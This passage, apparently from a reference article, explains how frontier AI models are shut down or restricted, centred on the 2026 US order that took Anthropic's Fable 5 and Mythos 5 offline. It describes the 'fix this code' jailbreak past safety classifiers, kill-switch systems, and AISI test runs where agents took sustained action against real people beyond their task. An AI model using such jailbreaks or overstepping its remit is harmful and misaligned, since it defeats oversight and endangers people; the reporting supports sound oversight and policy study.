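# Switching off and restricting frontier AI agents worldwide: kill switches, geofences and access by citizenship

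## What does it mean to switch off or restrict an AI model?

Switching off an AI model means stopping it from running or cutting off everyone's access to it. Restricting a model means keeping it running but limiting or blocking its use for people in some countries, people of some nationalities or some kinds of request. Until 2026 these decisions were made mostly by the companies that build the models, but that year governments began to claim a role. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company saw no way to comply except to disable both models for every customer. They stayed off until 1 July. That summer, AI systems being tested at several organisations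 took actions their operators had not intended, and lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed laws on an emergency "kill switch" for AI.

### Models, weights and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so whether it can be switched off depends on who has them.

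The weights of a hosted model stay on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and users send their requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone may download, run and alter them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, disconnecting users from a data centre, or closing it, is enough to stop nearly all present AI services, whereas a shutdown command to a machine on the user's own premises works only if the machine can be reached remotely and its owner does not tamper with it. "Nearly all" is more accurate for the strongest models than for AI in general, since open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year in November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

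A model on its own only produces output, such as text or computer code. It becomes an agent when other software lets it use tools (a browser, a terminal, a company's email system) and work on a long task by itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats agents as a major focus of development. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, summarises the report's definition of agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks.

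### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer at a bank asks a coding agent, built on a hosted model, to find out why payments fail on certain dates. The agent software on her computer sends her instruction, the relevant files and a list of available tools to the provider's servers, with a key that identifies the bank's account. The servers first check the account and reject the request if the provider has suspended it. The provider can also use a geofence, which estimates the programmer's rough location from the request's internet address and blocks requests from certain countries. A restriction by nationality, or citizenship layer, would act at the same point, but the request doesn't include her citizenship, so the provider would need to have asked her or the bank beforehand.

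A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, describes one such arrangement. Classifiers check every request together with everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a file containing attack code could trigger a block even if the user typed none. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes by default to a fallback model, a weaker model from the company's Opus line, which answers under its own name and continues the conversation until the user switches back. Customers who connect their own software to Claude have to set up a fallback themselves; otherwise, a blocked request just stops.

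Withholding some abilities in this way while keeping the service running is a capability downgrade, and it does not always need a second model. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail, can get past such refusals. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and let through roughly one in twelve, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

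If a request reaches the data centre, an operator can still halt the model that processes it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes one system for doing this, Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November 2026 for its internal research. Each research job has an identifying number, and the engine that runs the model checks with a central service that the job still has permission before answering each request. Once a person or a monitoring system marks the job as stopped, the engine stops answering, though the job's own code may keep running and sending requests. The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of traffic. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails. These figures come from OpenAI and concern its research machines. In Head Topics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch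 to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*, the company says the systems that serve customers already have tools for a quick shutdown.

The reply sent to the programmer's computer is often an instruction to use a tool, such as opening a log or running a test. The agent software carries out the instruction and sends the result to the provider as a new request, and a long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times. Because every request goes through the provider's servers, a shutdown or suspension that takes effect partway through a task stops it at the next step. It does not undo earlier steps, such as sending an email.

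Customers can also intervene through the tools, without the provider. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product for this (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

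### The restraints compared

The table assumes a hosted model.

| Restraint | Whom it affects | Who can apply it | How fast it works | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Every user in every country | The developer or the cloud company that runs the model; a government, by an order to either | In one evening for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes; Anthropic restored access after 19 days |
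| Account suspension | One person or organisation, with all its agents | The provider; an organisation can also halt its own agents | From the agent's next request | Yes, account by account |
| Geofence | Everyone who appears to be in a given country, whatever their nationality | The provider | From the next request, once the provider has chosen the countries | Yes |
| Citizenship layer | People of given nationalities, wherever they are | The provider, if it has reliable proof of nationality | Slowly, since identity checks must come first | Yes |
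| Capability downgrade | Anyone who asks about a blocked subject, or accounts that the provider rates as risky | The provider | Within a single request | Yes; users can often return to the stronger model, though the same request may trigger the block again |

None of these lets a developer control copies of an open-weight model that other people hold. A cloud company that runs such a model can suspend customers, but they can use the same weights elsewhere.

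Unlike the other layers in the table, restriction by citizenship existed mostly in theory for a mass-market service when the US government asked for it. According to a post on the website of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, sponsored by the training company QA, restricting access by location is technically easier than restricting it by nationality, and a platform with hundreds of millions of users has no simple way to divide them by citizenship unless it knows who each of them is. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), gives the same reason for the scope of the June withdrawal: Anthropic could not verify nationality at scale, so an order about foreigners became in effect a global shutdown.

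### Stopping a system and denying a capability

The term "kill switch" has a narrow and a wide sense. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, use it for a means of rapidly shutting down processes that seem to be contributing to an ongoing harmful or unwanted event. They compare it with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants. On Mondaq, the term means any technical way of preventing access to a technology. The June withdrawal fits this wider sense but fits the narrow one poorly. By Anthropic's account, nobody had shown the company a jailbreak that had led to any harm. The order's purpose, like that of export controls, was to keep an ability away from certain people.

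A tool that restricts who can use a model, or where, may be useless for stopping an agent that misbehaves. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes a cyber evaluation in which agents were given internet access. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to take sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. A geofence or nationality check would not have prevented this, because the operator was a British public body entitled to use the models. Someone needed to be watching the runs and able to stop them. AISI has since added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

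Denying someone a capability means keeping it from them over time and across providers, which stopping one process does not do. Suppose a criminal uses a hosted model to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network, and the provider notices and ends the session within seconds. The provider has stopped the process, but the criminal can open another account under another name or go to another company. Anthropic argued along these lines about the jailbreak behind the June order, claiming that the abilities it demonstrated were widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the general problem exists whether or not it was right in that case.

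A full shutdown keeps the criminal away from that model, but it also takes the model from the hospital's security team, which may have been using it to find the same weaknesses first. The abilities that make an agent dangerous in some people's hands are the ones other people need, and in cybersecurity, attack and defense can look identical until the last step. According to Anthropic, the disputed technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read code and fix any flaws in it. The model must find a flaw to fix it, and anyone who knows of an unrepaired flaw can use it to attack. The US government's worry and Anthropic's reply that defenders use this ability every day can therefore both be right.

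Biology has the same difficulty. Fable 5's classifiers block a large fraction of requests in virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic advises against using the model for professional biology research. Trusted access is a partial answer, in which a developer or a government vets users and gives fuller capabilities to those who pass. Anthropic already vets people who do defensive security work for fuller access to its Opus models, but it had promised only to consider something similar for Fable.

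### What agents could do by December 2026

How much it matters whether AI agents can be switched off or restricted depends on what they can do, and their measured abilities grew quickly in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of the update, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fell short of people on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer.

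In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such curves mislead. He draws on data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that agents manage far shorter tasks in messy everyday work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. This is a strong objection to forecasts of how soon agents will replace researchers. It has less force for cyberattacks, where success, such as obtaining a password, is often as easy to check as in a benchmark.

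AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, provides the most direct evidence on that point. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of its research section. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

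The test was easier than a real break-in. The network had no human defenders, some of its Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. AISI regards the results as a minimum, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so OpenAI's ordinary customers do not get this performance. Someone who defeated the safeguards or held the weights could come much closer to it.

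## What happened when two Anthropic models were withdrawn worldwide in June 2026?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic presents Fable 5 as the version for the general public. An older model, Opus 4.8, takes over from Fable 5 when a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival one. Mythos 5 answers cybersecurity requests itself. It went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic began in April for organisations that defend important software. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme. Someone who got fully past Fable 5's safeguards would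 in effect be using Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell openly.

Before the launch, outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a short first trial, and Anthropic wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an anonymous source close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had also tested Fable 5 and approved its release. No formal approval process existed yet. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a voluntary one, but it was not due until the end of July, according to the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

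### The letter of 12 June

By Friday 12 June the administration had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. An official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the models (*Scoop*, 2026). By thezvi's account, the company had 90 minutes' notice. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

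The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes a copy of the letter that Bloomberg saw. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It did not restrict Anthropic's other models. Breaches would bring criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, but he gave no details of what had prompted the order.

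The letter did not mention American users, but they lost access the same evening. Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner living in America counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because a French programmer living in Chicago was also covered, as were Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company could not check nationality in real time. Any customer left connected might have been a foreigner, and each mistake could have been an offence, so Anthropic disabled both models within hours.

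Officials may have wanted the model withdrawn for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government meant to block Fable 5 for Americans and foreigners alike, and used export controls because they were available. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick in a call that evening that the order meant the model could not remain available. "That's the point," Lutnick replied. The exchange comes from unnamed people familiar with the call, but it fits the official's statement to Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems. It also fits the response to Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country,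 even a close ally, would be illogical. Exempting Britain would have made sense if the only aim had been to keep the model from adversaries.

### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic's technical staff immediately began meeting officials every day, mostly by video. On 15 June they went to the Commerce Department, where the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined them. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, later met Lutnick. People who spoke to Wingrove and Metz said Amodei kept a low profile in the negotiations, which reduced friction.

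A second letter from Lutnick, dated 26 June, eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 but not on Fable 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of American companies and federal agencies on the list at more than 100. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

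Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model, since it knew the approved organisations by name and knew almost nothing about the public using Fable 5. The exemption for foreign employees also made the citizenship rule workable on a small scale. Commerce let foreigners use Mythos 5 because they worked for an approved organisation, so Anthropic did not have to check anyone's citizenship.

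Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology rules, records that the directive took effect on 12 June and was revoked on 30 June. The controls therefore lasted 18 days, slightly less than the "three weeks" in some press reports. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on 1 July, and the company promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for further Glasswing partners, including those abroad, so Bove's description of the outcome as a return to the position before the order was premature for that model.

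### "Fix this code"

Amazon's report is the technical basis of the affair. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in software vulnerabilities whom Anthropic asked to review the report, gives the fullest public description of it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers took open-source programs with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review this code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they then asked the models to "fix this code", Fable 5 complied. The researchers turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs in several further manual steps.

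An attacker could use the same technique on someone else's software by comparing the repaired code with the original to see where the flaw had been. But Moussouris regards the request as ordinary defensive work and denies that it bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic later called the technique a method of bypassing them, and said that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same output, because one way to test a repair is to attack the flaw and see whether the attack still works.

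Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and helped renegotiate international export controls on hacking software. One party to the dispute chose her as a reviewer, although she told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### The competing accounts

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, set out the administration's case in a post on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the post in detail. The table compares his account and those of other sources on the government's side with Anthropic's.

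| Question | The government's side | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | Serious: Sacks says that it made a cyber weapon operable | Narrow: it exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models can also find |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes: Sacks says that Amodei would neither fix the jailbreak nor withdraw Fable 5 | Its statements of 12 and 30 June mention no such request; the first says that the government had given it only verbal evidence |
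| Did Chinese access play a part? | An unnamed source told Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having reached Mythos | The White House did not raise the matter in talks about the jailbreak |
| Was the order connected with earlier quarrels? | No, according to Sacks | It called the order a misunderstanding |

The evidence that Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 is fairly good. Sacks was repeating what he had heard from people inside and outside government, but the official who spoke to Axios said an attempt to get a pause had failed, and Politico, as Bove relates, reported that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull the model back (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs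 in line*). All these sources speak for the government or were reporting its requests, and Michael's department was in a legal fight with the company. Even so, thezvi, who rejects almost everything else in the government's case, accepts that Anthropic refused and thinks it should have taken the model down while it argued.

"Refused to fix" is more doubtful. Moussouris wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic later trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases by the company's own figures, but also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. Building it took part of the following two weeks. On the Friday afternoon, Anthropic's only quick options were to withdraw the model or restrict it much further.

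The Chinese connection is the weakest part of the government's case. Unauthorised outsiders had reached Mythos in April, using information from a data breach. According to thezvi's summary of its reporting, The Verge concluded that the later story had confused an older incident with the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter mentioned Chinese military intelligence, but only as a risk, and the regulation he relied on required a general risk of that kind.

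Politics is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the order. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Senator Mark Warner publicly asked whether objective security concerns were driving the decision, according to CyberScoop. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that its officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her might have helped bring on the order (Kahn, 2026, *'Fix this code'*). Willison (2026) reproduces another remark to Axios, that the solution might come down to an "attitude fix". These accounts don't prove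 that officials invented the security concern, but they suggest that officials might have spent longer on the phone with a company they were on better terms with before sending it a letter.

### Could weaker models do the same?

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic had named only GPT-5.5 as a model with the same ability. By 30 June it had compared more models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Anthropic also tested eight models on the single demonstration of an exploit, and all of them produced it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

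If those results are right, the disclosed technique gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. But the results come from the company whose product was at stake, and it did not report in its post how many attempts each model needed or how much help each was given. About 100 security professionals gave the results some outside support in an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They wrote that GPT-5.5, the newer Claude models and Kimi could all review code for flaws in a similar way. But Moussouris, who also signed the letter, says the other signatories had not read Amazon's paper.

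The test material has a more basic weakness. The flaws were old, simple or deliberately planted, and a task that Haiku can do doesn't show how much better Fable 5 is. The government's real fear was that a user who could get past the safeguards on easy code might also get past them on hard code. To settle this, thezvi proposes taking real, unrepaired software in which Mythos found a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both missed, and seeing whether Fable 5 reveals the flaw when asked to fix the code. Anthropic reports no such test in its post.

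Anthropic's answer to this worry is that it set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a technique could get through this outer margin and still be far from anything dangerous. On this view, Amazon's technique got only into the margin and did not unlock what made Mythos notable, the ability to find several flaws and chain them into an attack by itself. That is plausible and consistent with Kahn's description of the report.

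The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit of the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's testers agree that both sets are "extraordinarily strong". Their opinion of the older set matters most because the dispute was about those safeguards. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members pressed him, he said that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic thus cites in its defence the same office that Kessler pointed to for the analysis. Both could be telling the truth, because safeguards can be strong in general and still have a weakness that worries an official, but outsiders can't tell without CAISI's own findings.

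### Amazon's several roles

Amazon, the whistle-blower, has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to the Financial Times (quoted by thezvi), and supplies much of the computing power on which Claude runs. It also sold Fable 5, which AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced to its customers on launch day. Amazon's report cost the company sales and endangered its investment, so a plot against Anthropic is an unlikely explanation.

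How the finding reached the White House remains unclear. A White House official told WIRED that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the vulnerabilities on the Friday, and another source said that Jassy had tried Amodei first and got no answer. The Financial Times heard that Jassy had raised broader concerns about frontier models, without focusing on Anthropic. An anonymous source told thezvi that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable 5, while WIRED reported that Amazon routinely tests such models. In July, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, and insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon told Semafor only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it does not discuss those conversations.

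### What Anthropic promised

In return for lifting the controls, Lutnick obtained Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and deal with them, to help develop standards for future models and to report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic's own post is more specific. It promises to:

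- give chosen government bodies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release with help from Anthropic's staff;
- investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share new safeguards for independent testing and threat reports before publication;
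- set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests;
- work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard of security and evaluation.

Anthropic says the list combines work already under way with new proposals. It contains no dates or amounts. More importantly, it does not oblige the company to wait for approval before releasing a model or to withdraw one when officials ask, which was the subject of the dispute between the two sides.

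Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. "Fix this code" would probably score low on the first measure, if Anthropic's comparison is right, and high on the last, now that newspapers have printed it. With such a scale, both sides might have had more specific things to argue about than whether the jailbreak was "serious", but they would still have had to decide what score justifies a withdrawal.

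### What is still unpublished

Neither Amazon's report nor the evaluation that Kessler said lay behind the order has been made public. CAISI's view of the safeguards is known only from Anthropic, and the contents of Lutnick's letters are known from copies that reporters obtained. It is also unclear what Anthropic did between 12 and 26 June to have Mythos 5 restored. The second letter mentions "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, but gives no details.

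Reporting up to October 2026 names no other developer that received an order of this kind, but the Commerce Department sends such letters privately to individual companies, so others could have gone unreported. OpenAI came closest when it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the company calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not cooperate voluntarily. Michael still used Anthropic as his example in October when he argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line.

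## Is using a model from abroad an export that a government can forbid?

Under American law as of June 2026, using a model from abroad is probably not an export that the government can forbid in most cases, though no court has ruled on the question. Export law lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country or reach a foreigner inside it. Users of a hosted model never hold the model, so the order to Anthropic treated the use of a service as the transfer of a thing. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export law, directed at the "mere usage" of a model.

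### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

Most exports need no licence. To check, a company usually looks up its product's code on a public control list and sees whether that entry requires a licence for the country in question. Part 744 of the regulations adds restrictions based on the buyer or the purpose, such as a weapons programme, and these can apply to products not on the list.

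BIS can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was also an "is informed" letter, but it covered every foreigner in the world. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that individual decisions like this become precedents, which can add up to a framework before anyone sets out to design one.

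An export normally means sending something out of the country, but the June order also covered foreigners living in America, through the rule on deemed exports. A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. A laboratory in Texas that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa therefore needs a licence if sending the designs to India would require one.

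### What the June letter relied on

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls this choice odd. The order covered all foreigners, including people from unlisted countries such as Canada who did not work for an intelligence service, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

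Commerce could reply that Anthropic did not know who most of its users were, so any foreign account might have belonged to Chinese intelligence. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, expected the government to need a precautionary argument like this for a blanket ban, and pointed out that it would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which is disputed. The argument would also leave § 744.22 without limits, because an intelligence service can use a false name to buy almost anything online, and that possibility alone would bring every foreign customer under the rule.

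The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits a powerful new model much better than the first, but it only helps to show that Commerce may control the model, not that using the model counts as exporting it.

The ordinary route would have been an entry on the control list, and the Biden administration had created one. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and listed certain model weights under the code 4E091. In May 2025, after industry and allied countries protested, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the entry was still in the regulations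 when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. But using the entry would have meant reviving a policy that his own department had said stifled American innovation, and it would have covered only the weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive.

### Does a user receive the model?

The letter's restriction on releasing the models to foreign nationals relies on the deemed-export rule, and the Harvard essay finds this the most problematic part.

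A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has traditionally looked for the transfer of something that embodies the technology, typically source code. A Fable 5 user sees only the text of an answer, not the model's source code, weights or design. If providing that text is not a release, Commerce had no authority under the deemed export rule to stop foreigners inside the United States from using the model.

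BIS's long-standing treatment of cloud computing supports the same conclusion. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that a company renting out computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". On that view, a firm in Warsaw that rents a server in Virginia receives no export. A hosted model differs somewhat, because its provider supplies answers as well as computing power. But the model's weights stay on the provider's servers, just as the rented server stays in Virginia.

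Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model through its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic could hardly deny this danger, since it has often accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, though the process is difficult and inefficient. The deemed-export rule still expressly excludes object code. If the chance of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

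This comparison is persuasive but not conclusive. Distillation might be a more practical way of copying than reverse engineering, because the copier needs only similar abilities, not the original weights. But it takes an enormous number of questions, so that risk could justify limits on accounts that send that many, but is a poor reason to cut off someone who asks ten a day. The exclusion of object code also covers only releases inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is still an export.

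A more promising argument for the government is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for the development or use of other controlled items. Rozenshtein suggests that this arguably covers some answers, such as instructions that would help an adversary build controlled tools for cyberattacks. Anthropic clearly releases an answer to the person who reads it, so this argument avoids the problem of showing that a release occurred.

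But this theory covers only answers that contain controlled information, and most do not. Ordinary information, such as a recipe, does not become controlled because a model wrote it. Lutnick's letter named the models but did not specify any class of answers or the controlled items that those answers might help someone make. Commerce would again have to argue from what a model might output in future, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. The theory could support an order to block certain answers to foreigners, but it gives much less support to an order that withdraws the whole model.

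Anthropic might also have relied on § 734.7, which exempts published software (roughly, software widely available to the public). The Harvard essay considers this a plausible defence. The exemption suits an open-weight model better than Fable 5, which anyone could use but nobody could download. To claim it, Anthropic would have to argue that offering access amounts to publishing the model, which is hard to reconcile with its best argument, that access releases nothing. But if Commerce argues that access does release the model, it strengthens the case for the exemption, because Anthropic then arguably released Fable 5 to the whole public on 9 June, three days before the letter. Commerce would have less trouble with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations.

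### Three people under the same rules

If an engineer from India on a temporary visa copies and tests weights for a model developer in San Francisco, she receives the technology itself, so her access is probably a release and therefore a deemed export to India. Her employer needs a licence only if the weights are under some control, and the June letter imposed one. A colleague with permanent residence could do the same work without a licence, because he is not a foreign person under the regulations. The legal case for export controls is strongest for people like this engineer, but Rozenshtein points out that excluding them might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government. It would also make foreign experts harder to recruit.

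A user in Paris is outside the United States, so the deemed-export rule does not apply to him. Commerce would have to show that something controlled crosses the border when he uses the model. If the model runs in Virginia, the weights stay there and only an answer travels to France. The older advice on cloud services suggests that this is not an export unless the answer itself contains controlled technology. If the developer moved the model to a server in Frankfurt to serve him faster, it would be sending the weights abroad. The government could require a licence for that, even if he could still use a copy in Virginia without one.

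The foreign student in Ohio is the hardest case for Commerce. Nothing leaves the country when she uses a model that runs in Virginia, so the government depends entirely on the deemed-export rule and on the claim that an answer releases the technology behind it. Commerce would need a different legal argument for the user in Paris, even if both typed the same question and read the same reply.

If Commerce were right about the student, her university could also have a problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies that they could be making deemed exports whenever foreign employees or contractors reach a controlled model through company software, even indirectly. A university whose library search tool used Fable 5 might have needed to know the immigration status of everyone who searched the catalogue.

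### Emergency economic powers

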